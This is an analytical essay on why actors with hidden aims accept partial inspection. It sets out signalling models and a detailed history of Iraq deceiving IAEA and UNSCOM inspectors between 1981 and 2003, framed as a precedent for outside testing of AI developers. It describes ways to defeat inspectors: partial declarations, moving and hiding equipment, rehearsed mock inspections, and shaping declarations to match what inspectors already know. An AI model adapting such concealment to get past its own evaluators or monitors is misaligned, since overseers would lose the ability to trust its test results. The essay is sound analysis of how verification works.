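# Why actors with hidden aims accept partial inspection: arms-control precedents and AI developers

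## Why accepting inspection does not by itself show good intentions

In arms control, inspection means that outsiders check what a state says about its weapons. They usually work for an international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states with civilian nuclear plants do not divert material to bombs. Inspectors visit sites, take samples, read records and question staff. Most inspection is partial, meaning that the inspected party keeps some control over what the inspectors examine, when they examine it, or what they report. Iraq, North Korea and Syria each admitted inspectors on such terms while concealing what the inspectors had come to find.

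Companies that develop advanced AI models now have a similar arrangement with outside testers, who examine the models on terms that the companies help to set. The comparison concerns what an outsider may conclude from a developer's consent to testing. That question arises whether or not the developer has a hidden aim, meaning a purpose or programme that it conceals and that inspectors would want to know about, and this comparison does not imply that any developer has one.

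Accepting inspection would be good evidence of honesty if honest states accepted it and states with secret programmes refused. We might expect this pattern because an honest state gives up only some time and privacy, while a state with a secret programme risks exposure. The three states above did not follow it, and work in economics from the 1970s helps to explain why.

### Signals that inform and signals that do not

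In economics, a signal is a visible choice from which others draw conclusions about something they cannot see. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed the idea for employers, who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be.

His example has two groups of applicants, one whose members are each worth 1 to the employer and one whose members are each worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1, in money and effort, and the more productive group half that. Education adds nothing to anyone's output in the example, so its only use is as a signal. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied that long would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than taking the low wage. A more productive one would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better.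 Only the more productive applicants therefore get the education, so the employer can tell the two groups apart. Economists call this outcome separating.

Now suppose the employer asks for only 0.4 units and the groups are of equal size. The employer pays 1 to anyone below that level and the average worth, 1.5, to anyone who reaches it. Both groups do better by studying (the less productive applicant nets 1.1, the more productive one 1.3), so everyone studies and the employer learns nothing. This outcome is called pooling. The less productive applicants are practicing mimicry, which means doing what a better applicant would do in order to pass for one. The outcome is stable because the employer's expectations keep coming true and no applicant gains by dropping out alone. As Spence points out, a job can keep an entry requirement that conveys no information.

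A signal can separate the groups only if it is a greater burden for the worse type. Spence stresses that this condition is not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one would be too little to distinguish the productive applicants and three would be more than it was worth to them. He also notes that if the rewards of education were too large relative to its burden, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. Both problems also apply when the signal is accepting a visit from inspectors.

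### When an actor with a hidden aim says yes

Suppose an actor must accept or refuse an inspection. Accepting brings a benefit B, such as trade, aid or standing, and has a direct cost c in staff time, disruption and the exposure of legitimate secrets. Refusing costs R, which covers sanctions, suspicion and, at the extreme, attack. If the actor has a hidden aim, the inspectors find it with probability p, the detection probability, and the actor then loses L. (L includes any benefits that other parties take back after the discovery.)

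An actor with a hidden aim therefore expects B − c − pL from accepting and −R from refusing. It accepts when the first is larger, which means when p is below

p* = (B + R − c) / L.

An honest actor has nothing for inspectors to find, so the term pL drops out and the actor accepts whenever B + R is greater than c. This ignores false alarms, which would expose honest actors to some of the same risk.

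If B = 10, R = 20, c = 5 and L = 100, then p* = (10 + 20 − 5) / 100 = 0.25. Only the proportions between these values matter. An actor with a hidden aim accepts inspection if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 25%, and refuses if it thinks the chance is higher. If R, what the actor loses by refusing, rises to 60 and the other values stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.65, and the same actor may accept an inspection that it thinks is more likely than not to expose it.

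Suppose 30 of 100 actors have a hidden aim, and an inspection has a fixed probability p = 0.4 of detecting it. If the pressure to accept, R, is 20, those 30 refuse and the 70 honest actors accept, so acceptance is conclusive evidence of honesty. If R is 60, all 100 accept, and an outsider learns nothing from an actor's acceptance. Greater pressure thus makes acceptance less informative, but it also lets inspectors examine the actors with hidden aims. On average, they catch 12 of the 30, while the other 18 receive the same clean report as the 70 honest actors.

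The separation at the lower pressure also depends on honest actors always accepting inspection, and they might not. If an inspection is so intrusive that c rises to 40, then c exceeds B + R and even an honest actor refuses. The problem of lumps reappears here. Suppose the only regimes on offer are a short guided visit, with p at 0.1 and c at 5, and an unlimited search, with p at 0.9 and c at 40. With R at 20, everyone accepts the visit and refuses the search, so neither response distinguishes honest actors from those with hidden aims. Separating them requires an inspection intrusive enough to push p above p* but with c low enough that honest actors still accept.

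How R compares with L matters as much as the size of either. If outsiders punish refusal exactly as severely as proven guilt, R equals L, and p* is above 1 whenever B is greater than c. An actor with a hidden aim then accepts any inspection, because refusing guarantees the punishment, while accepting brings it only if the inspectors succeed. A state under threat of invasion may face roughly this choice.

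Work on signalling between states arrives at similar conditions. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can put a cost behind a claim. He can sink costs by incurring them in advance, as when a state mobilises troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty he will suffer later if he fails to follow through. Inspection fits this distinction loosely. The direct cost c resembles a sunk cost, and it cannot separate the two kinds of actor because both bear the same c for the same reward. Only pL separates them, because it comes later and falls only on an actor whose claim of innocence is false. If the inspected party can reduce p, it also reduces that penalty.

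The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that when states mistrust each other, trustworthy ones can use costly signals to reassure one another if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. An inspection that exposes almost nothing involves almost no risk, so an untrustworthy actor can accept it just as easily. It is less settled how well this describes real states. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, note that there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

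Accepting inspection may still be useful even when it reveals nothing about an actor's intentions. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, names two major ways these institutions might influence states: by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. An inspection agreement could fail as a signal and still work as a commitment, because inspectors may make a secret programme slower and more expensive to run.

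### How refusal became expensive: election observers

So far we have treated R as a number fixed in advance. In practice it depends on what outsiders have come to expect, and the history of election monitoring shows how that expectation can grow.

In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista invited observers from the Organization of American States and the United Nations to an election. Both organisations declined, saying they lacked the facilities. Nobody at the time took the observers' absence as a sign of fraud. By 2006 observers were attending more than 80% of the world's elections, including those held by leaders such as Slobodan Milošević and Robert Mugabe, who rigged the vote anyway. When Iran held its 2009 election without observers, politicians abroad cited their absence as a reason to doubt the result.

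In *Catch Us If You Can* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde explains the change as a signalling process. Hyde argues that the first governments to invite observers were democratising ones that wanted to show their commitment to democracy when the international benefits of being democratic were growing. Leaders who meant to cheat wanted the same benefits, and some had a fair chance of fooling the observers, so they invited observers too. Once outsiders believed that every honest government invited observers, a government that did not looked guilty. In the terms used above, a rise in B started the process, and the spread of the practice then raised R. On Hyde's account, the practice can spread without activists campaigning for it.

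Kelley (2008), in *Assessing the complex evolution of norms*, gives signalling a smaller part, attributing the rise of election monitoring to an interaction of self-interest, emerging norms and fundamental shifts of power in the international system. Both accounts agree that self-interest played a part, but they differ on how much else it took to make refusing monitors damaging, and so perhaps on how easily refusal could become less damaging again.

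Some governments that cheated moved the manipulation to the months before polling day, or relied on biased media coverage rather than stuffed ballot boxes, because election observers were less likely to detect or criticise those methods. Observers responded by arriving earlier and examining more of the process. Many governments still received damning reports. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *In search of fair elections*, Hyde warns observers that governments are "trying to have it both ways", though she also thinks monitors have on balance made elections fairer.

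The parallel with elections is limited because an election takes place in public on a known date, and opposition parties have strong reason to look for fraud and report it. Inspectors at a weapons laboratory have no opposition party to help them and depend far more on what the host chooses to show them, which probably makes p lower and easier for the host to control.

### What a clean report is worth

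If accepting inspection proves little, the evidence has to come from what the inspectors do. A clean report is stronger evidence that nothing is hidden if the inspectors would probably have found it. We can calculate how much stronger with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose an outsider starts by thinking that there is a 30% chance of a hidden aim. Suppose also that actors of both kinds accept and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. An honest actor then always gets a clean report, and an actor with a hidden aim gets one with probability 1 − p. After a clean report, the chance of a hidden aim is

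0.3 × (1 − p) / [0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7].

The arithmetic is easier to follow with 100 actors, 30 of whom have a hidden aim.

| Detection probability p | Hidden aims missed (of 30) | Clean reports in all | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 27 | 97 | about 28% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 85 | about 18% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 73 | about 4% |

The report barely changes the estimate at p = 0.1 but removes most of the suspicion at p = 0.9. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a reader who does not know what the inspectors could see cannot tell which kind of report they are reading.

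Repeating a weak inspection helps less when each inspection has the same gaps. Ten clean inspections at p = 0.1, each with an independent chance of success, would lower the estimate from 30% to about 13%. But if all ten omit the same building or rely on the same records that the host has edited, their failures are not independent. In the worst case, the nine later reports add nothing to the first, and the estimate stays at about 28%.

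The 4% figure also assumes that actors with a hidden aim accepted an inspection that had a 90% chance of exposing them. With B, c and L as before, they would knowingly accept it only if R were 85 or more. At lower pressure they would refuse, unless they had badly underestimated the inspectors. The actor's decision therefore depends on the value of p it believes, while the strength of a clean report as evidence depends on the true value.

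The value of p can also vary within a single inspection. Inspectors usually start from a declaration, the inspected party's own account of what it has. They can check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it says is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it includes everything it should. Suppose a state declares three plants, and an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that it has a secret fourth. Inspectors who measure and sample at the three declared plants might have a 90% chance of catching a false statement about any of them, but only a 5% chance of finding evidence of a fourth if it exists. A clean report would then be strong evidence that the declaration is correct, but it would lower the outsider's estimate of the chance of a secret plant only to about 29%.

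Checking that a declaration is complete requires evidence that the host did not supply, such as a foreign supplier's export records, satellite photographs or testimony from someone who worked at an undeclared site. Completeness is also harder for an honest state to demonstrate, because opening any number of sites does not prove that no others exist. Partial inspection tends to favour checking correctness because the host's declaration largely determines where inspectors go first.

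### Other reasons to let inspectors in

The threshold p* describes an actor that weighs a known risk against a known loss. Real governments may have accepted inspectors for at least five other reasons, which can overlap and which the formula captures poorly or not at all.

Inspection may provide cover for a secret programme. A state under nuclear inspection can buy reactors, train engineers and import equipment that suppliers would deny to a state outside the system, and all of this may help the secret programme. The hidden aim makes B larger for such a state. This reverses Spence's condition, because accepting is then worth more to the dishonest actor than to the honest one. Evidence for this explanation would be a plan from the outset to use the inspected programme's people, purchases or buildings for the secret one.

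An actor with hidden aims may accept inspection even if it expects to be caught eventually, because it wants the time or benefits it can gain before then. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a programme in any one year, the programme has about an even chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%) of going undetected for three years. That could be long enough to finish a weapon or collect several shipments of aid. Such an actor would probably cooperate less once it had what it wanted.

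Some actors probably misjudge p. With R at 20, an actor that believes p is 0.1 expects to lose 5 by accepting and 20 by refusing, so it accepts. If p is actually 0.5, its expected loss from accepting is 45. New measuring techniques, or information passed on by foreign intelligence services, could produce an error of that size. The usual sign of such an error would be an improvised concealment effort that begins or changes abruptly after the inspectors' first visits, with declarations amended to match.

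An actor can also obstruct inspectors to protect a secret unrelated to the inspection. A government with no forbidden weapons left might still keep inspectors away from the leader's bodyguard, its conventional defences or evidence that it lied in the past. A company might restrict access to protect its trade secrets. In the model this is a high c, which gives an actor that is honest about the matter under inspection a reason to bargain for partial inspection and then dispute access. Restrictions on scope are therefore weak evidence of guilt, just as acceptance is weak evidence of innocence. How strongly a restriction suggests guilt depends partly on whether the protected sites and documents are connected to what the inspectors are looking for.

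Poor control over one's own organisation is the explanation that fits the model least, because the model treats the actor as a single decision-maker. A leader may order full disclosure while officials hide material to protect their careers, or destroy records that the inspectors will later need. Subordinates may have lied to the leader for years about what existed. The declaration can then be false even if no one at the top decided to deceive. The best evidence for this is internal orders, where they survive, and records that contradict each other in ways that serve no purpose. Outsiders seldom see such papers during an inspection, so they can easily mistake a disorganised government for a deceitful one.

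## How Iraq hid weapons programmes from inspectors, 1981–1995

### Inspectors at the declared sites

Iraq was under nuclear inspection for years before the 1991 Gulf War. It belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq declared what nuclear material it had and where it kept it, and inspectors visited those places to confirm that none was missing.

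Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, claiming that it could soon have yielded material for weapons. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, disagreed. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* reported that he thought IAEA inspectors or the French technicians on site would detect any secret work there "with very high probability". His estimate applied only to a declared reactor where foreigners worked, not to buildings that Iraq had never declared.

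Iraq's secret bomb programme took shape that same year. According to *Deception Activities*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar "reportedly" convinced Saddam Hussein, four months after the raid, that Iraq could stay in the NPT and secretly pursue a weapon without serious difficulty. FAS cites no source for this. In a memoir covered by Fox News, Jaffar recalled that he was brought to Saddam in 1981 after 18 months in jail and that Saddam ordered him to build an atomic bomb. Both accounts could be true, but in Jaffar's the initiative came from Saddam.

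A uranium bomb requires enrichment, which raises the share of the rare isotope uranium-235. Iraq's main method used calutrons, machines with giant electromagnets that separate isotopes by mass. The technique dated from the 1940s, and nearly all American photo-interpreters were unfamiliar with it, according to *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996). Tucker, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, writes that to avoid suspicion, the Iraqis bought magnets 4.5 metres across from a European foundry as crude castings and finished them at home. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence, and its electricity supply was hidden because it came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away.

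FAS estimates that the programme had more than 20,000 employees and cost $7 to $10 billion over a decade, while Jaffar spoke of about 8,000 people directly or indirectly involved by the end of 1990. Even at the lower figure, the programme was large, yet a decade of inspections failed to reveal it.

In November 1991 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities and that its reports had indicated no significant diversion of material under safeguards, but that Iraq had nevertheless circumvented the system (Hansard, 1991). Both statements could be true because inspectors mainly checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and most of the secret programme lay outside it. According to an IAEA article, much of the secret programme was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre that inspectors already visited.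 They had no authority to demand the information and access that the agency later gained under a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol.

Iraq also misused facilities it had declared. *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), a chronology by the IAEA's director general, describes a secret project in safeguarded facilities to make several kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiate it in a reactor at Tuwaitha and separate out the plutonium. The inspectors probably missed the project because Iraq had made the fuel secretly, so nothing was missing from the stock they counted.

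Iraq certainly used some of the inspected programme's people, purchases and buildings for the secret one. Jaffar, for example, was head of reactor physics at Tuwaitha. The evidence that Iraq planned this from the start is much thinner, because it rests largely on the advice that FAS reports without a source. Such a plan would suggest that Iraq accepted inspection as cover. NPT membership was only part of that cover. According to FAS, Iraq's real petrochemical industry made many purchases look ordinary, and suppliers' governments asked fewer questions because the West favoured Iraq in its war with Iran.

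### Resolution 687 and its three steps

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile work, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear work.

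Under the procedure, Iraq would disclose everything it had, the inspectors would verify the disclosure, and Iraq's weapons and weapons plants would then be destroyed or made harmless under international supervision. The economic sanctions the Council had imposed after the invasion would remain in the meantime, and disarmament was a key condition for lifting them.

On paper, Iraq accepted nearly full inspection. The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy documents, take samples and interview staff, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Tucker calls it the most intrusive international inspection regime ever implemented. The Iraqi government at first rejected these rules as an infringement of its sovereignty, but signed on 14 May 1991 after heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. In the signalling model, R, the penalty for refusing, was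 so high that almost any government would have accepted, whatever it was hiding.

Iraq still controlled the first step, because only Iraq could write the declaration that the inspectors needed in order to know what to count and where to begin.

### What Iraq declared in April 1991

The fullest account of what followed is UNSCOM's report in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). According to UNSCOM's reconstruction, a high-level committee that included the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, decided in the spring of 1991 to hand over only part of Iraq's arsenal, mainly the least modern weapons. Iraq would keep the means of production and the technical documents needed to revive its programmes. It would also understate its chemical weapons work, especially on the nerve agent VX, and deny ever having had an offensive biological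 programme.

UNSCOM had to infer much of Iraq's concealment policy from false declarations and other evidence, but Iraq later acknowledged that in 1991 it had limited its disclosures to keep substantial prohibited weapons and capabilities.

Butler (1998), in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, gave the quantities when he was head of UNSCOM.

| Weapons | Declared in 1991 | Kept back |
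|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Special (chemical or biological) missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all |

Iraq declared enough weapons to appear compliant. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and they could confirm that these weapons existed as described. This was real disarmament, but Iraq had kept about two-thirds of its missile force and more than half of its chemical munitions.

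Iraq was bolder with its nuclear programme, telling the United Nations on 18 April that it had nothing to declare. The IAEA asked for clarification the next day, and on 27 April Iraq sent a list of nuclear materials and facilities. According to a second FAS page, the list covered only material that Iraq had already reported under safeguards, along with 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium-processing plant at Al Qaim. It left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, as well as Al Atheer, where Iraq was developing the weapon itself.

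Iraq prepared these sites before any inspector arrived. A report from Al Atheer, which UNSCOM obtained in 1995, records that the plant's managers received orders in April 1991 to remove evidence of its purpose, alter the buildings, move documents to hiding places, develop cover stories and hold mock inspections. At Tuwaitha, according to Tucker, workers razed the building where calutrons had been tested and covered the site with earth.

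### The pursuit of the calutrons

Iraq's nuclear declaration stood for about ten weeks. American analysts had satellite pictures of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq that they could not identify. Information from a human source helped the IAEA's second inspection team, which arrived in June 1991, to recognise them as calutron magnets. Inspectors had already visited Tarmiya at short notice in May, and the Iraqis claimed it was a plant for testing high-voltage transformers. They said the first calutrons inspectors saw were mass spectrometers, which are ordinary laboratory instruments.

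In late June the Iraqis loaded several calutrons onto flatbed trucks and drove them from Tuwaitha to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors glimpsed the cargo, but the trucks had gone by the time Iraq let them into the barracks. UNSCOM's headquarters in New York used American satellite intelligence to follow the trucks to a military depot at Fallujah and sent the location to the team by secure link. The inspectors arrived as the trucks were leaving, then chased and photographed them while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

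The Security Council sent a delegation to Baghdad to demand access. On 7 July Iraq declared a substantial secret enrichment programme and admitted exploring four enrichment techniques. On 18 July the IAEA's governing board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. The plutonium project became known at the end of the month, when Iraq gave the next inspection team a list of previously undeclared material.

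A second confrontation began on 24 September, when inspectors searching a building in Baghdad found documents and microfilm on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi soldiers held them in the car park and said they could go if they left the documents behind. The inspectors stayed for four days, and the Iraqis then let them go with the documents.

Tucker calls the pattern "cheat and retreat". When the inspectors produced evidence that Iraq could not explain away, the government admitted what the evidence showed, presented the admission as complete and waited for the next discovery. It also tried to learn how much the inspectors knew, and over time its declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. A match between a declaration and the inspectors' own information was therefore almost no evidence that the declaration was complete, because Iraq might simply have worked out what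 they knew. The inspectors eventually responded by withholding some of their information.

Iraqi intelligence also made surprise inspections less effective. Agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice before inspectors flew by helicopter to a remote site so that it could stand down its air defences, which gave it a clue to the destination. The first no-notice inspections had been very productive, but after 1992 inspectors repeatedly found nothing, and at several sites the Iraqis had cleaned up beforehand. The inspectors took a long time to understand why, partly because secrecy was foreign to the United Nations' way of working. Inspectors may also have found nothing at some sites because there had never been anything there.

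### Weapons destroyed in secret

The photographs from Abu Ghraib seem to have alarmed the Iraqi leadership. Iraq said in 1996 that it had formed a high-level committee under Tariq Aziz on 30 June 1991, two days after the inspectors took the photographs. The committee decided to admit the enrichment programme and to secretly destroy some of the weapons that Iraq had kept back. However, the orders sent to Al Atheer show that a committee of this kind was already at work in April.

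That July, Iraqi crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They also melted down components and later dumped others in rivers and canals. This broke Resolution 687, which required international supervision of the destruction. UNSCOM learned what Iraq had done only in March 1992, after telling Iraq that it had evidence of retained weapons. Iraq then claimed that the weapons no longer existed and that it had kept no record of destroying them.

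These claims undermined the inspectors' main method, the material balance, which compares what a country produced or imported with what it used, destroyed or still holds. Each entry needs some independent support. For Iraq's imported Scud-type missiles, the supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery figures and the engines' serial numbers. Iraq had imported 819 missiles and said it had used 686 in war, tests and training. UNSCOM had watched the destruction of 48, and Iraq claimed to have destroyed the other 85 itself. Iraq could have chosen that last figure to make the total come to 819, so UNSCOM excavated the burial sites in 1996 and 1997. It identified engine remains from 83 of the 85 missiles, which left only two of the 819 unaccounted for.

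No supplier could say how many weapons and parts Iraq had made itself. An Iraqi inventory listed seven home-built missiles among those destroyed, but the excavators found no trace of them.

Iraq also used the destruction to hide equipment. In July 1991 Major Izzadin al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard, an elite security force, received a shipment of missile components and production tools that were supposed to have been destroyed. He hid them at his villa outside Baghdad until March 1992, when the Guard moved them elsewhere. UNSCOM learned this from the major and others who took part. Other evidence of diversion is less clear. Iraq said that ten truckloads of missile parts had gone to a remote site called Al Alam, but aerial images from that month showed more than 100 vehicles there. The images do not show what the other vehicles were carrying, and Iraq never explained them.

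Before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons from its main chemical weapons plant. The Iraqis packed the pieces in shipping containers and moved them repeatedly between sites around Baghdad until 1996. That year UNSCOM found other undeclared equipment from the plant and asked about it, and Iraq presented the 197 pieces in the summer of 1997. Iraq said the containers had been at Taji, north of Baghdad, since 1991, but Butler reported that there was no sign of them at the Taji factory in 1994 and that 20 containers appeared there in mid-1995. An inspector could have visited every hiding place and found nothing if the containers were elsewhere at the time.

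### The biological programme and the missing growth media

Iraq's most complete deception was its denial, from April 1991 until July 1995, that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. It declared no biological weapons, so inspectors had no declared stock to examine and no starting figure for a material balance.

Two weeks before the first biological inspection team reached the Salman Pak laboratory in August 1991, the Iraqis demolished several buildings that had survived the war, including one that held a chamber for testing inhaled agents. They bulldozed the site and burned its documents. At Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert, they told inspectors they were making animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. The plant had so few safety measures that many UNSCOM inspectors concluded nobody could have made biological weapons there. Iraq later admitted producing thousands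 of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at the site.

An engineer could see a flaw in the pesticide story, because Al Hakam's spray dryer could produce particles too small to settle on crops, which would instead stay in the air and reach deep into a person's lungs. UNSCOM also noticed that Iraq's list of ten scientists included senior officials and technicians but no middle managers. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme.

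The strongest evidence came from Western suppliers of growth media, the nutrient material in which laboratories grow bacteria. They told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of it in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons. Iraq said the other 17 had gone to regional health clinics for diagnosing patients, and that all these clinics had burned down in riots after the war.

Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of diagnostic media a year, however, so 17 tons would have lasted them more than 75 years. Most of the imported types were not ones that hospitals use. They also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because growth media spoils quickly after opening. This evidence showed that the official explanation was false, though it did not prove that Iraq had filled a weapon. Iraq could not alter the suppliers'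 records as it could its own.

In April 1995 UNSCOM reported to the Security Council that there was a high risk Iraq had bought the missing material for biological weapons. On 12 May the Council extended sanctions, as it had at every previous review, according to a Washington Institute chronology. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but denied ever putting the agents into weapons.

### Kamel's defection and the chicken farm

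By June 1995 UNSCOM was considering whether to move the missile and chemical files from investigation to routine monitoring, according to its briefing reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008). UNSCOM and Iraq had an implicit deal that Aziz would supply some facts about the biological programme if UNSCOM's June report was positive enough. In July Saddam threatened to end cooperation unless the Council made progress towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August.

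On 8 August Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. The government had to assume that he would tell the inspectors what he knew, so it made disclosures before he could. On 20 August an Iraqi general invited UNSCOM's chairman to a farm that the general said belonged to Kamel. A locked chicken house there was full of boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, along with microfiches, computer disks, photographs and prohibited components. Iraq also admitted that it had loaded biological agents into 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs, which it claimed to have destroyed in 1991.

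The government blamed Kamel, claiming that he had hidden the documents without the leadership's knowledge. That explanation fits the evidence badly, although poor control over officials can make a government look deceitful. The Al Atheer report referred to orders from a committee, and officers of the Special Republican Guard had looked after the documents for years. Aerial images showed containers being delivered to the farm the day after Kamel left the country. Defectors told UNSCOM that security officers had gathered the papers from several places and sorted them into those to hand over and those to keep. The collection contained nothing from the defence ministry and little on production methods, so it was probably another partial disclosure.

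After August 1995, UNSCOM obtained information that undermined much of its earlier work. Iraq had continued with banned projects after March 1992, when it claimed to have declared everything. In 1993 and 1994 its engineers tried to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring. They also secretly test-flew missiles that they were converting for a prohibited role. UNSCOM also learned that Iraq had run a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon and had left the programme out of its earlier admissions.

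In the 1999 United Nations report, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years, both about the weapons programmes and about banned work that continued under UNSCOM's monitoring. UNSCOM had to revise positive conclusions that it had already reported to the Security Council. It acknowledged that it had generally reached those conclusions by accepting Iraq's declarations at face value, so they were generally not independent confirmation of what Iraq had declared.

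In 1999, UNSCOM had reason to stress Iraq's dishonesty because it was defending its demands for further access. Its finding about 1991–1995 still looks reliable, because UNSCOM was admitting its own failure and Iraq conceded many of the main facts. What Iraq still possessed by 1999 is a separate and harder question.

Inspectors had uncovered parts of Iraq's weapons programmes before Kamel defected. In 1991 they used satellite pictures and a human source to expose the enrichment programme, and five weeks before he left, suppliers' records forced Iraq to stop denying that it had a biological weapons programme. But these methods worked where outsiders already had some information. Missile work that Iraq did under UNSCOM's monitoring came to light only after an insider threatened to talk.

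### Why Iraq let the inspectors in

Iraq's desire to end sanctions explains much of its behaviour towards UNSCOM, including the timing of its admission about biological weapons, the bargaining of June 1995 and the deadline that followed. Tucker also attributes the rarity of open confrontations after the first years to Iraq's hope that the embargo would be lifted. But this desire does not explain why Iraq hid its weapons programmes. UNSCOM believed that with full cooperation it could have finished its missile work in a relatively short time, so a government that cared only about sanctions would have done better to disclose everything in April 1991.

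At least at first, the government probably also hoped to restart its weapons programmes later. That would best explain its policy of handing over older weapons while keeping production equipment and technical documents. Harrer takes this view of the early concealment in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), though she adds that Iraq's own scientists knew a restart would be virtually impossible.

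Iraq also had surprisingly little to lose at first from being caught. It was already under sanctions, so being caught mostly meant that they continued and that Iraq lost the item found and some credibility. Refusing inspectors altogether risked another war. Because R was so large and L, the loss on discovery, was so modest, Iraq could accept inspection even if it expected the inspectors to find a good deal, and it could hide one more container of equipment at little extra risk. In the long run this was probably a miscalculation. Tucker credits UNSCOM's detective work with persuading the Council to keep sanctions in place when France and Russia were pressing to lift them.

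Iraq may also have expected the inspections to be brief and weak, and it had good reason to. A decade of safeguards had missed a programme employing thousands of people, and Resolution 687 gave the IAEA only 45 days to plan the removal of Iraq's nuclear weapons capability and another 45 to carry out the plan once the Council approved it. Iraq's claim on 18 April that it had nothing nuclear to declare suggests that it did not expect much scrutiny. So does its abrupt change of plan after Abu Ghraib, when, within a few weeks, the leadership amended its nuclear declaration and destroyed much of what it had kept.

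The evidence for this motive is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite. A government that orders mock inspections at a secret plant expects real ones, and probably expects the inspectors to be competent enough to need fooling. The closest thing to a direct statement is Iraq's explanation for the missing destruction records, that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". Iraq wrote that in November 1997, when it badly needed an excuse for having no records. It may also have destroyed the weapons without records to hide how many it had owned.

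## Why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had largely disarmed, 1995–2003

Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995 left UNSCOM with little trust in Iraq's declarations. The inspectors reasoned that people who had hidden weapons and papers for four years were probably still hiding some, and set out to discover how. Much less remained hidden than they thought. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, quotes a retrospective CIA study. The CIA concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed or dismantled most of its undeclared items in 1991 and had ended its major concealment operations in 1995. Yet Iraqi officials kept delaying inspectors, emptying rooms before they arrived and turning them away at the gate.

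### The search for the people doing the hiding

UNSCOM began by working out what concealment on this scale would require, according to its 1999 report to the United Nations. Someone with technical knowledge had to decide what to keep, which pointed to the commission that ran Iraq's weapons factories. Buying parts abroad required front companies, a speciality of the Mukhabarat, an intelligence service. UNSCOM found direct evidence of the Mukhabarat's involvement in 1995, when it discovered missile guidance parts on their way into Iraq. Moving the material required reliable drivers, and aerial images from 1991 showed Special Republican Guard vehicles carrying nuclear equipment away from inspectors. UNSCOM concluded that the Special Security Organization (SSO) probably directed the whole effort, partly because SSO officers had seized Kamel's chicken farm about ten days before inspectors saw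 the documents there.

The Special Security Organisation (SSO) mainly protected Saddam and his palaces and watched for disloyalty in the army's elite units. Inspectors who traced hidden documents therefore ended up at the sites of the organisations that kept him alive and in power.

In March 1996 UNSCOM inspected sites that it associated with concealment, but Iraq refused entry to several. Longer standoffs followed in June and July. During the June standoffs, U-2 surveillance aircraft photographed vehicles moving at SSO and Special Republican Guard buildings next to presidential areas, and UNSCOM judged that the movements were part of the concealment. On 22 June its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed on special procedures for inspecting sites that Iraq considered sensitive and on a joint programme of work that treated concealment as a priority issue.

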